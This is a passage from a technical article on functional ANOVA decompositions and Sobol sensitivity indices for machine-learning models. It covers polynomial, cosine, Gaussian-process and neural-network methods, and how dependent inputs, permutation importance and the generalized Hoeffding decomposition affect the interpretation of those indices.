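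$$S_u = \frac{\sum_{k \text{ using exactly } u} c_k^2}{\sum_{k \neq 0} c_k^2}.$$

Potts and Schmischke (2021), in *Interpretable Approximation of High-Dimensional Data*, give this rule for any orthonormal basis whose functions are products of one-variable functions. For the total index $T_i$, the numerator is the sum of the squared coefficients of every basis function that depends on $x_i$.

Legendre polynomials are orthogonal for an input that is uniform on $[-1,1]$. Scaled so that their squares average 1, the first three after the constant are

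$$\psi_1(x) = \sqrt3\,x, \qquad \psi_2(x) = \tfrac{\sqrt5}{2}(3x^2-1), \qquad \psi_3(x) = \tfrac{\sqrt7}{2}(5x^3-3x).$$

In this basis, the worked example $f(x) = x_1 + x_2^2 + 2x_1x_3$ becomes

$$f(x) = \tfrac13 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\,\psi_1(x_1) + \tfrac{2}{3\sqrt5}\,\psi_2(x_2) + \tfrac23\,\psi_1(x_1)\,\psi_1(x_3).$$

The squares of the last three coefficients are $1/3$, $4/45$ and $4/9$. These are the variances of the three terms, so the indices are again 0.385, 0.103 and 0.513.

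A term can also need several basis functions. If the model contained $x_1^3$ instead of $x_1$, its main effect would be

$$x_1^3 = \tfrac{\sqrt3}{5}\,\psi_1(x_1) + \tfrac{2}{5\sqrt7}\,\psi_3(x_1).$$

The squared coefficients are 0.120 and 0.023. Both basis functions use only $x_1$, so the variance of its main effect is the sum, 0.143. The total variance is 0.676, so $S_1 = 0.211$.

### Polynomial chaos expansions

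A polynomial chaos expansion is a model of this kind whose polynomials match the distribution of each input, such as Legendre polynomials for uniform inputs and Hermite polynomials for Gaussian ones. The name comes from Norbert Wiener's work on random processes in the 1930s and is unrelated to chaos theory. In 2008, Bruno Sudret showed how to calculate Sobol indices from the expansion's coefficients. Nearly all the computation then goes into finding those coefficients, usually by a least-squares fit to outputs at sampled points.

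A polynomial expansion in $d$ inputs that includes all terms up to total degree $p$ has $(d+p)!/(d!\,p!)$ coefficients. For $p = 3$, this number grows from 35 with four inputs to 286 with ten and 18,424 with 46. If there are fewer data points than coefficients, the least-squares problem has no unique solution. Sparse versions of the method therefore keep only a small subset of the polynomials.

Polynomials also fit jumps poorly. Suppose a model's output steps from $-1$ to 1 as a uniform input passes zero. The output has a variance of 1. The squared coefficients of $\psi_1$ and $\psi_3$ are 0.750 and 0.109, and that of $\psi_2$ is zero, so the best cubic captures only 86% of the variance. The relative error $r$ in Panin's bound would be 0.375. If a forest of decision trees is approximated by such an expansion, the resulting indices are exact for the expansion but not for the forest.

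### Cosines and the selection of terms

Potts and Schmischke use waves instead of polynomials as basis functions. For inputs between 0 and 1, these are products of $\sqrt2\cos(\pi k x)$ with $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$. They limit the expansion to terms that involve few inputs, usually at most two, and to a few low frequencies within each term. They fit the coefficients by least squares with a penalty on large values, calculate the Sobol indices, delete the terms with the smallest indices and fit the rest again.

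One of their tests uses a standard function with ten inputs, five of which do not appear in the formula:

$$10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3-0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5.$$

Potts and Schmischke had 200 data points, with random noise of variance 1 added to the outputs. A fit with every main effect and every pair had 76 coefficients and a mean squared test error of 4.99. The last five inputs accounted for little of the fitted model's variance, and removing them reduced the error to 2.50. Keeping only the five remaining main effects and the pair $\{1,2\}$ reduced it to 1.36. When they repeated the final fit on 100 new datasets, the median error was 1.43. The best of four standard methods in an earlier benchmark had an error of 4.36. The test outputs contain noise too, so even the true function would have an error of about 1.

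This comparison favours the cosine model, because Potts and Schmischke used test errors to choose its settings and because only two of the function's inputs interact. On five real datasets, their order-two models had lower errors than the best results they found in earlier papers. The improvement ranged from less than 1% on data about controlling an F-16's ailerons to 42% on data about noise from aircraft wing sections. Potts and Weidensager have since developed a version with randomly drawn frequencies.

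### Gaussian processes with zero-average kernels

A Gaussian process model bases its predictions on the similarity between points. Its average prediction has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,K(x, x^{(i)}),$$

where $x^{(1)}, \ldots, x^{(n)}$ are the training points. The kernel $K$ scores how similar two points are, and the weights $\alpha_i$ come from solving a system of linear equations. Most kernels combine all the inputs into a single score, so the formula does not separate the terms.

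Durrande, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2011), in *ANOVA kernels and RKHS of zero mean functions for model-based sensitivity analysis*, construct a kernel that does separate them. They start from an ordinary kernel $k$ for one input. Let $m(x)$ be the average of $k(x,s)$ over $s$, and let $M$ be the average of $m(s)$. The modified kernel is

$$k_0(x,x') = k(x,x') - \frac{m(x)\,m(x')}{M}.$$

Averaging over $x$ turns $k(x,x')$ into $m(x')$ and $m(x)$ into $M$, so the average of $k_0(x,x')$ is $m(x') - m(x') = 0$. For example, if $k(x,x') = 1 + xx'$ and the input is uniform on $[-1,1]$, then $m(x) = M = 1$ and $k_0(x,x') = xx'$.

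The kernel for all the inputs is the product of the factors $1 + k_0(x_j,x'_j)$. Multiplying out these factors gives one product for each set of inputs, so the terms of the model are

$$f_u(x_u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \prod_{j \in u} k_0(x_j, x^{(i)}_j).$$

Each term averages to zero over all of its inputs, as the classical decomposition requires, and calculating it doesn't require the lower-order terms.

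Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2022), in *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited*, add a separate weight for each order of interaction and use the model for prediction. They also give a formula for the variances. Let $L_j$ be an $n \times n$ table whose entry for training points $i$ and $l$ is the average of $k_0(x_j,x^{(i)}_j)\,k_0(x_j,x^{(l)}_j)$ over $x_j$. Apart from the weight for the order, the variance of a term is

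$$\mathrm{Var}(f_u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,\alpha_l \prod_{j \in u} L_j(i,l).$$

These averages have exact formulas for a commonly used kernel with Gaussian inputs, so Lu and colleagues first transform each continuous input to make its distribution approximately Gaussian. Transforming each input separately in this way does not change the Sobol indices.

The zero-average condition can greatly change how complex a model appears. An earlier additive Gaussian process without the condition seemed to need an interaction among all eight inputs of pumadyn, a dataset from a simulated robot arm. Lu and colleagues matched its accuracy with a constrained model in which two main effects and one pairwise interaction explain over 99% of the variance. Without the condition, the terms are not identifiable. In a test with two inputs and nine random starts, the unconstrained model converged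 to three different solutions, while the constrained model converged to the same one every time.

A model with many inputs still has too many terms to list. With 22 inputs there are more than four million. In a paper for the AAAI conference in 2026, Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, calculate each input's Shapley effect without listing them. Because this effect shares each interaction equally among its inputs, the calculation needs sums over all sets of a given size. These sums appear as coefficients in a product:

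$$(1+z_1t)(1+z_2t)\cdots(1+z_dt).$$

The coefficient of $t^q$ is the sum of all products of $q$ different $z$'s. Multiplying the factors one at a time takes about $d^2$ steps, while listing every subset of the $z$'s takes about $2^d$.

The same method can divide a single prediction among the inputs. Mohammadi and colleagues timed this version on artificial datasets with 500 points and between 8 and 100 inputs. With 22 inputs, it took 0.62 seconds on average, while a direct calculation took over 2,600 seconds. The direct calculation did not finish within five hours with 25 inputs, but the new method took a few seconds with 100. These times exclude fitting the model. An exact fit takes time proportional to $n^3$ for $n$ training points, so Mohammadi and colleagues approximate it by summarising the training data with a smaller set of points.

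A longer preprint of the paper from 2025 caps interactions at order five and adds tests on real data. On nine datasets, the researchers selected the top 20% of inputs by Shapley effect and trained a random forest on those inputs alone. On sonar data, the forest classified 95% of cases correctly, compared with 76% when they selected inputs by first-order index. Selection by Shapley effect did better than selection by first-order index on seven datasets, equally well on one and slightly worse on one. A ranking from an ensemble of decision trees matched the Shapley effect's results on six. The tests did not include the total index, which also counts interactions.

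Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that interpretability need not reduce predictive performance. Their experiments measure the speed and quality of the explanations but do not compare the Gaussian process's accuracy with that of an unrestricted model, so they do not test this conclusion directly.

### Neural networks with exact integrals

Averaging a neural network over some of its inputs normally requires many runs. Limmer, Udluft and Otte (2024), in *Neural-ANOVA*, avoid this by training a network $F$ whose derivative is the model. With two inputs between 0 and 1, the model is

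$$f(x_1,x_2) = \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}(x_1,x_2),$$

and training adjusts $F$ until this derivative fits the data. Integration undoes differentiation, so the average of $f$ over the square depends only on the values of $F$ at the corners:

$$f_\varnothing = F(1,1) - F(0,1) - F(1,0) + F(0,0).$$

The difference between $\partial F/\partial x_1$ at $x_2 = 1$ and at $x_2 = 0$ is the model's average over $x_2$ alone. Subtracting $f_\varnothing$ from this average gives the main effect of $x_1$.

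For instance, if training produced $F = x_1^2x_2^2/4$, the model would be $f = x_1x_2$. The corner formula gives $f_\varnothing = 1/4$. The derivative of $F$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_1x_2^2/2$, which increases from 0 at $x_2 = 0$ to $x_1/2$ at $x_2 = 1$. Subtracting $f_\varnothing$ from this increase gives $f_1 = x_1/2 - 1/4$. The classical decomposition earlier gave the same main effect, with slope $1/2$, for a product of inputs uniform on $[0,1]$.

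With $d$ inputs, the network must fit the data through a derivative of order $d$, and the constant needs $2^d$ evaluations of $F$. The variances of the terms are averages of squares, which the values at the corners do not give directly, so Limmer and colleagues suggest estimating them by sampling. On the Ishigami function, a standard test with three inputs, the estimated indices were 0.305, 0.439 and 0.256, compared with true values of 0.314, 0.442 and 0.244.

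The method was tested on three artificial functions and three real datasets. The table compares its root mean squared errors on test data, averaged over ten runs, with those of an ordinary neural network and a neural additive model, which has one small network per input and no interactions.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Neural-ANOVA, all orders | Neural-ANOVA, up to pairs | Neural additive model |
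|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishigami function | 0.00017 | 0.00012 | 0.00012 | 0.0508 |
| Electrical circuit function | 0.00006 | 0.00013 | 0.00011 | 0.0161 |
| Piston function | 0.00005 | 0.00017 | 0.0162 | 0.0386 |
| Wing noise | 0.044 | 0.090 | 0.119 | 0.123 |
| Power plant output | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.057 |
| Concrete strength | 0.074 | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.071 |

Neural-ANOVA was less accurate than the ordinary network on all three real datasets, even when it included interactions of every order. On the wing noise dataset, its error was twice the ordinary network's. The reported errors on the real datasets may also be slightly too low, because Limmer and colleagues excluded training runs that diverged.

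Training took 858 seconds on the seven-input piston function, about seven times as long as for the ordinary network. The researchers consider their implementation practical for up to about ten inputs. The popular ReLU activation is unsuitable because it makes the network piecewise linear, so the network's higher derivatives are zero almost everywhere and can't fit the data.

*Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler way to get terms that average zero. The researchers build each term from products of S-shaped curves, one curve per input. They shift each curve so that it averages zero over the recorded values of its input, and ordinary training then adjusts the position, steepness and weight of every curve. The resulting terms are also more stable. When the researchers fitted models with pairwise terms to ten random samples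 of California housing data, their score for disagreement between the fits was 0.035, compared with 0.071 for a neural additive model extended to pairs, which did not impose the zero-average rule.

### Dependent inputs break the sum of squares

All these methods take the inputs to be independent. The rent model shows what goes wrong when they are not. For an input that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the basis function after the constant is $\psi_1(x) = 2x - 1$, and the model is

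$$10 + 4x_1 + 2x_2 = 13 + 2\psi_1(x_1) + \psi_1(x_2).$$

In both towns, half of the flats are large and half have balconies, so the squared coefficients are 4 and 1. The formula therefore gives size an index of 80% in both towns, and in town B it leaves out the 2.4 that the covariance adds to the variance.

The distribution of each input also matters. Potts and Schmischke use cosines that are orthonormal for uniform inputs, but they only rescale real data to fit between 0 and 1, which does not make it uniform. Their California housing model includes longitude and latitude, and its indices are computed as if every point in a rectangle around the state were equally likely, including points in the Pacific. The methods of Lu and colleagues and of Park, Kong and colleagues adapt to the distribution of each input but not to dependence between inputs, which Lu and colleagues name as a limitation.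 Some researchers adapt the basis to dependent inputs.

### The cost in accuracy

A model restricted to low-order terms predicts well if the true function has few important high-order interactions. Lu and colleagues found many datasets where this seemed to hold. On SUSY, a set of five million simulated particle collisions, they used a model whose terms each involved at most two inputs to separate two kinds of event. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.865, compared with 0.867 for the best neural network. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. The model reached its best AUC with only ten terms.

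Across 24 regression datasets, however, the Gaussian process had an average error of 0.475, compared with 0.455 for gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, and 0.445 for a neural network. The other two models ran with default settings, so tuning them could have widened the gap. In classification, the Gaussian process had the highest average accuracy over 29 datasets, at 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for gradient boosting and 86.3% for the neural network.

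Park, Kong and colleagues' results are similarly mixed. Over nine datasets, their model with pairs had the same average rank as XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, and ranked better than an ordinary deep network. But average ranks do not measure the size of the differences. The model's error was 4% lower than XGBoost's on abalone age, but 13% higher on California house prices and 11% higher on wine quality. Potts and Schmischke's good result on California housing therefore does not establish that pairs are enough there, since they compared their model only with an earlier kind of neural network.

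Leaving out high-order interactions can lose much more accuracy when those interactions matter. On the piston function in the table, Neural-ANOVA has an error of 0.00017 with all orders, but dropping every term above pairs from the same trained network raises the error almost a hundredfold. On Madelon, an artificial classification dataset, Park, Kong and colleagues' model scored an AUC of 0.587 with main effects alone and 0.605 with selected pairs, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

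Including all higher-order terms is rarely practical, since 50 inputs already form 19,600 triples. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches for the terms during fitting. The fitting procedure repeatedly proposes adding, removing or exchanging inputs in a term, and tends to keep changes that fit the data. It can also copy an existing term and add one more input, reaching high-order interactions step by step. On the Madelon dataset, this raised the AUC to 0.854, close to XGBoost's 0.884, and the most important term was an interaction among four inputs.

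A model can also be less accurate for reasons other than missing interactions. On the concrete data, Neural-ANOVA with terms of all orders had an error of 0.103, compared with 0.071 for the neural additive model, which has no interactions, and 0.074 for the ordinary network. Limmer and colleagues attribute Neural-ANOVA's poor result to having few data points for eight inputs. If a restricted model has a higher test error than an unrestricted one, that is a reason to look for missing interactions, but the cause may instead be how the restricted model was trained.

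## What changes when the inputs are dependent

The classical formulas can fail on even the simplest model once its inputs are dependent. Suppose that $f(x) = x_1$ and that the two inputs are jointly normal, each with average 0 and variance 1, with correlation $\rho$. The model does not use $x_2$. But the conditional average of $x_1$ given $x_2$ is $\rho x_2$, so the formula for the first-order index gives

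$$S_2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[f(x) \mid x_2])}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))} = \mathrm{Var}(\rho x_2) = \rho^2.$$

If $\rho = 0.9$, an unused input appears to account for 81% of the variance. The first-order index of $x_1$ is 1, so the two indices add up to 1.81.

The alternating sum of conditional averages gives an interaction as well:

$$f_{12}(x_1,x_2) = x_1 - x_1 - \rho x_2 + 0 = -\rho x_2.$$

This "interaction" depends on only one input, $x_2$, and cancels that input's spurious main effect. The total index of $x_1$ is $1 - \rho^2 = 0.19$, because someone who knows $x_2$ already knows most of $x_1$. The total index is therefore smaller than the first-order index, which is impossible when the inputs are independent.

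In *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011) estimated the classical indices of $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ with dependent inputs. They obtained 0.64 and 0.65 for the two inputs and 0.41 for the interaction, which sum to 1.7.

### Why the classical results fail

The proof of orthogonality requires $x_j$ to have the same distribution at every setting of the other inputs, which fails when the inputs are dependent. Even two main effects can then have a nonzero covariance. For the model $x_1 + x_2$ with the normal inputs above, their covariance is $\rho$.

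The variance identity fails for the same reason, since it needs every covariance to be zero. In town B, where large flats usually have balconies, the covariance accounts for the extra 2.4 in the rent's variance.

Pick-freeze has a different problem. Its mixed points combine values from unrelated rows, which destroys the dependence between the inputs. Half of the mixed flats in town B are large without a balcony or small with one, although only a fifth of the real flats are. The mixed points follow town A's distribution and the original rows follow town B's, so the estimators converge to something between the two. For the size of a flat in town B, large samples give these results:

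| Quantity | From its definition | From pick-freeze |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.914 | 0.703 (Saltelli estimator) |
| Total index | 0.346 | 0.541 (Jansen's estimator) |

In town A all four numbers are 0.8. To make Jansen's estimator match the definition in town B, the analyst would have to draw the new value of $x_i$ from its distribution given the other inputs in the row. The analyst can seldom get that distribution directly from recorded data, and so usually has to fit another model.

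### Conditional and marginal averaging

When the inputs are dependent, there are two different ways to average a model over the inputs outside a set $u$; the two are equivalent when the inputs are independent. Conditional averaging draws the other inputs from their distribution given $x_u$, which yields $E[f(x) \mid x_u]$. Marginal averaging draws them from their own joint distribution, whatever the value of $x_u$. To estimate the marginal average, an analyst sets $x_u$ to a chosen value in every record, keeps the other inputs as they are, runs the model and averages the outputs. Plotting these averages against the values of a single input gives a partial dependence plot, which *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger et al., 2023) describes as one of the most popular ways to display an input's effect.

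For $f(x) = x_1$, the conditional average rises by $\rho$ for each unit of $x_2$, while the marginal average is zero at every $x_2$. In town B, conditional averaging gives a rent gap of 5.2 between large and small flats, and marginal averaging gives 4, the coefficient in the formula.

Conditional averaging gives the best prediction of the output for someone who knows only $x_u$, and it uses only combinations of inputs that occur. When it assigns an effect to an input the model doesn't use, such as body mass index in Chen and colleagues' mortality model, it is correct that the input carries information about the output. But it cannot show whether the model uses an input. With $\rho = 0.9$, the curve for $x_2$ would show a strong effect even though changing $x_2$ does nothing.

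Total indices come in the same two versions, which Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) compare in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. Both are half the average squared change in the output when a new value replaces $x_i$. In the conditional version, the new value comes from the distribution of $x_i$ given the other inputs, and in the marginal version it comes from the distribution of $x_i$ alone. The marginal index is zero exactly when the model does not depend on $x_i$, a result that Borgonovo and colleagues credit to Verdinelli and Wasserman. For $f(x) = x_1$, the marginal index is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, whatever the correlation between the two inputs.

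The conditional version is also 0 for $x_2$, but for $x_1$ it is $1 - \rho^2$. As the correlation approaches 1, this index approaches 0 even though $x_1$ is the only input in the formula, because $x_2$ nearly determines $x_1$. Conditional averaging is therefore an unreliable way to test whether the model uses an input, since the first-order index can be positive for an unused input and the total index can be close to 0 for a used one.

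### The objection from extrapolation

Marginal averaging runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, although it seems the obvious choice for finding out what a model uses. Borgonovo and colleagues call these combinations "impossible data" and give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

Hooker and Mentch (2019) show in *Please Stop Permuting Features* how this can mislead. They study permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values among the records and measures how much the model's error grows. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that this score equals twice the marginal total index if the loss is squared error and the model predicts perfectly.

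Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest on 200 points with two strongly dependent inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, so nearly all the points lay close to the diagonal of a square. The outcome was $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ had no influence. The forest's predictions depended almost only on $x_1$ near the diagonal, but on both inputs in the two empty corners.

This happens because each tree cuts the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each one. A rectangle that covers an empty corner must extend far enough to include some training points. In the corner where $x_1$ is large and $x_2$ is small, those may be points where both inputs are large or points where both are small, and the two groups have very different outcomes. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many records into the empty corners, which changes their predictions and makes $x_2$ appear important.

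A larger simulation used a linear true function of ten inputs. Five of them, $x_1$ to $x_5$, had a coefficient of 1, but only $x_1$ and $x_2$ were dependent. When all the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for a random forest, a neural network and a linear model. With a correlation parameter of 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_2$, the rankings for the forest and the network placed these two above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking for the linear model was still correct. More training data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but not when it was strong.

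The linear model's success shows that shuffling does no harm when the model extrapolates correctly. The scores go wrong because flexible models behave unpredictably where they had no data. Someone who wants to explain the fitted model can answer that this behaviour is part of the model. The forest does use $x_2$, because changing $x_2$ in the corners changes its output. Hooker and Mentch judge the scores against the true function, which does not depend on $x_2$, so the errors in their experiment are more about the world than about the forest.

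I find this answer only half convincing.

It shows whether the forest uses $x_2$, but the size of the score still depends mostly on predictions nobody would ask for. Those predictions matter if applicants can change one field of a form at a time, or if the model will be used on a population whose inputs are less strongly related. Otherwise, we learn little from them about how the model behaves in use.

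Another answer is to restrict the shuffling. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each input to a normal scale according to its rank, predict the input of interest from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert back. If the converted inputs are jointly normal, the new points follow the original distribution exactly. But the result is the conditional total index, which is low for inputs that others can replace. Hooker and Mentch also suggest refitting the model without the input. This shows whether the learning method can do without the input, not whether the existing model uses it.

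Accumulated local effects, introduced by Apley and Zhu, largely avoid both problems. The method changes $x_i$ by a small step in records that already have a similar value of $x_i$, averages the changes in the output, and sums these averages along the range of $x_i$. The points stay close to real records, and an unused input gets a flat curve because changing it never changes the output. However, the single-input curves do not add up to the model, and interactions need separate treatment.

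### The generalized decomposition

The generalized decomposition keeps the aim of writing the whole model as a sum of terms, but asks for less orthogonality. Stone (1994), in *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products*, studied approximations to an unknown function by sums of functions of a few variables each. According to Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, the weaker condition already appears in Stone's work, and Giles Hooker turned the construction into an optimisation problem in 2007. The problem is to choose the terms that minimise

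$$E\Big[\Big(f(x) - \sum_{u \subseteq [d]} f_u(x_u)\Big)^2\Big]$$

subject to hierarchical orthogonality:

$$E[f_u(x_u)\,g(x_v)] = 0 \quad \text{for every } v \subsetneq u \text{ and every function } g.$$

The smallest possible error is zero, since the terms can add up to $f$ exactly. Many sums achieve that, so the constraint is needed to choose among them. It requires $f_{12}$ to be orthogonal to every function of $x_1$ and to every function of $x_2$. It does not require $f_1$ and $f_2$ to be orthogonal to each other, because neither $\{1\}$ nor $\{2\}$ contains the other, so these two terms may covary.

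An equivalent condition looks much like the zero-average rule:

$$E[f_u(x_u) \mid x_{u \setminus \{i\}}] = 0 \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } u.$$

When the inputs are dependent, each term $f_u$ must still average to zero over any one of its inputs $x_i$ with its other inputs fixed, but $x_i$ now follows its distribution given those other inputs. This is equivalent to requiring $f_u$ to be orthogonal to every function of $x_v$, for every proper subset $v$ of $u$. The two conditions agree because a conditional average is the best prediction from the inputs it fixes, and the best prediction of $f_u$ from $x_v$ is zero exactly when $f_u$ is orthogonal to every function of $x_v$. If the inputs are independent, the condition reduces to the classical rule.

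What disappears is the formula that gives each term directly. With two inputs, averaging the decomposition given $x_1$ removes the interaction but leaves a trace of the other main effect, as Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, points out. The main effects must therefore satisfy two equations at once:

$$f_1(x_1) = E[f(x) \mid x_1] - f_\varnothing - E[f_2(x_2) \mid x_1],$$
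$$f_2(x_2) = E[f(x) \mid x_2] - f_\varnothing - E[f_1(x_1) \mid x_2].$$

For $f(x) = x_1$, the solution is $f_1 = x_1$ and $f_2 = 0$. The second equation becomes $0 = \rho x_2 - 0 - \rho x_2$, so the spurious effect of $x_2$ disappears. In the rent model, the main effects are $4(x_1 - \tfrac12)$ and $2(x_2 - \tfrac12)$ in both towns, with gaps of 4 and 2.

With two inputs, the constant and main effects together give the best additive approximation to $f$, because the interaction is orthogonal to every function of either input alone. With three inputs, this can fail. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent random signs, $x_3$ equals their product 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and $f(x) = x_1x_2$. The decomposition has a single term, the interaction $x_1x_2$, but the best additive approximation is $0.8x_3$, even though $f$ does not use $x_3$. The two differ because hierarchical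 orthogonality requires $f_{12}$ to be orthogonal to functions of $x_1$ alone and $x_2$ alone, but not to functions of $x_3$.

### Why the solution is unique

Suppose that two sets of terms both add up to $f$ and satisfy the constraint. Subtract one set from the other. The differences $h_u$ satisfy the constraint too, and with two inputs they obey

$$h_\varnothing + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + h_{12}(x_1,x_2) = 0.$$

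If we multiply this equation by $h_{12}$ and average, every product except $h_{12}^2$ averages to zero, so $h_{12}$ must be zero. Averaging the original equation gives $h_\varnothing = 0$. The equation then reduces to $h_1(x_1) = -h_2(x_2)$.

This says that some function of $x_1$ always equals some function of $x_2$. Under independence, that is possible only if both are constant, and a constant that averages to zero is zero. Dependent inputs need an extra condition to rule out anything else. The proofs for any number of inputs establish an inequality of the form

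$$E\Big[\Big(\sum_u h_u(x_u)\Big)^2\Big] \geq c \sum_u E[h_u(x_u)^2]$$

for some $c > 0$ and all functions that satisfy the constraint. If the sum on the left is zero, every $h_u$ must be zero, which proves uniqueness. The inequality also helps to prove existence, because it stops a sequence of ever better approximations from having terms that grow without limit while cancelling one another.

### Conditions for existence

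Stone requires the inputs to fill a box, such as all points with coordinates between 0 and 1, with a density that stays between two positive constants. This means no combination of inputs in the box is impossible or even extremely rare.

Potts and Weidensager describe Hooker's condition as grid closure, meaning that from any possible point you can move in each coordinate direction and reach another possible point. Taken literally, this condition does not guarantee a unique decomposition. Suppose two inputs each take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and either both are below 2 or both are at least 2. The condition holds because each input can change while the other stays fixed. But both inputs are always in the same half of the range, so an effect of which half they are in could be assigned to $x_1$ or to $x_2$.

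Chastaing and colleagues allow inputs without bounds. They require a joint density $p$ with respect to a product of measures, one for each input, and a constant $M > 0$ such that

$$p(x) \geq M\,p_u(x_u)\,p_{-u}(x_{-u})$$

for every way of splitting the inputs into two groups, where $p_u$ and $p_{-u}$ are the densities of the groups. Every combination must be at least $M$ times as likely as it would be if the groups were independent. In town B, the rarest flats make up 10% of the total and would make up 25% under independence, so $M = 0.4$ works.

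Correlated normal inputs fail this test. For two standard normal inputs with $\rho = 0.5$, the joint density is about 2% of the product of the separate densities at $(2,-2)$ and about 0.014% at $(3,-3)$. The ratio approaches zero farther out along this line, so no positive $M$ satisfies the condition.

Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, handle this case under two conditions. The first, non-perfect functional dependence, requires that anything two sets of inputs each determine is also determined by the inputs they share. The two-halves example violates this condition because $x_1$ and $x_2$ each determine the half but share no input.

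The second condition, non-degenerate stochastic dependence, requires a matrix $M$ with one row and one column for every set of inputs to be positive definite, meaning that $w^\top M w > 0$ for every nonzero vector $w$. The diagonal entries of $M$ are 1. Every other entry is minus the largest correlation between a function of one set and a function of the other, once the part that both sets determine is removed. With two normal inputs whose correlation is $\rho$, the only nonzero entries off the diagonal are $-|\rho|$, and the condition holds whenever $|\rho| < 1$.

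Il Idrissi and colleagues call their assumptions fairly reasonable, but the second becomes harder to satisfy as inputs are added. For three normal inputs with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the part of the table for the single inputs has three entries of 1 and six of $-0.5$. These add up to zero, so the table is not positive definite and the theorem does not guarantee the decomposition. The decomposition may still exist, since the condition is sufficient and nobody has shown it to be necessary.

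Inputs with finitely many categories are easier to handle. In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) construct a decomposition for any form of dependence, even if some combinations of categories never occur. They guarantee that it is unique only if every combination has a positive probability.

### Copies and near-copies

If $x_1 = x_2$ in every case, no condition of this kind can determine the main effects. The model $f(x) = x_1$ equals $x_2$, $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ and $100x_1 - 99x_2$ at every point that can occur. Each formula gives a different pair of main effects, and all of them satisfy hierarchical orthogonality, which does not require $f_1$ and $f_2$ to be orthogonal to each other. More data cannot distinguish the formulas. An analyst can run the model at points where the inputs differ, but those points lie outside the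 input distribution, so the model has to extrapolate. The practical choices are to remove one copy before training or to treat the pair as a single input.

When two inputs are nearly copies of each other, the decomposition is unique but may be too unstable to interpret. If two standardized inputs have a correlation of 0.99, the mean squared difference between the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ is only 2% of the variance of either, yet the first has only a main effect of $x_1$ and the second only a main effect of $x_2$. For two normal inputs, the constant $c$ in the inequality for main effects is $1 - |\rho|$, here 0.01, so a small change in the model can change the terms by up to 100 times as much in mean square. Two training runs could therefore produce models that predict almost equally well but whose decompositions attribute the output to different inputs.

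### The product of two correlated inputs

The product $f(x) = x_1x_2$ shows how dependence affects a model with an interaction. Let both inputs be normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, where $|\rho| < 1$. If $\rho = 0$, the product is a pure interaction, with no main effects.

The constant is the average of the product, $f_\varnothing = \rho$. Given $x_1$, the average of $x_2$ is $\rho x_1$, so

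$$E[f(x) \mid x_1] = \rho x_1^2.$$

The equation for the first main effect becomes

$$f_1(x_1) = \rho(x_1^2 - 1) - E[f_2(x_2) \mid x_1].$$

The inputs play the same role in the model, which suggests trying $f_1 = a(x_1^2 - 1)$ and $f_2 = a(x_2^2 - 1)$ with the same number $a$. Given $x_1$, the input $x_2$ has average $\rho x_1$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$, so its square averages $\rho^2x_1^2 + 1 - \rho^2$. Therefore

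$$E[a(x_2^2 - 1) \mid x_1] = a\rho^2(x_1^2 - 1).$$

Substituting this into the equation gives $a = \rho - a\rho^2$, and hence

$$a = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}.$$

The equation for $f_2$ gives the same value by symmetry. The interaction is what remains:

$$f_{12}(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2 - \rho - a(x_1^2 - 1) - a(x_2^2 - 1).$$

Averaging the interaction term over $x_2$ given $x_1$ gives $(\rho - a - a\rho^2)(x_1^2 - 1)$, which is zero because $a = \rho/(1 + \rho^2)$. The average over $x_1$ given $x_2$ is zero too, so the terms satisfy hierarchical orthogonality. Since the decomposition is unique, no other terms do.

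At $\rho = 1/2$, the coefficient is $a = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4$. The table splits the output at two points.

| Point | $f_\varnothing$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_{12}$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 2)$ | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 |
| $(2, -2)$ | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −6.9 | −4 |

The main effects are the same at both points because they depend only on the squares of the inputs. They predict a high output whenever an input is far from zero, which is usually right because positively correlated inputs tend to have the same sign. At the much rarer point $(2,-2)$, this prediction is wrong and the interaction corrects it.

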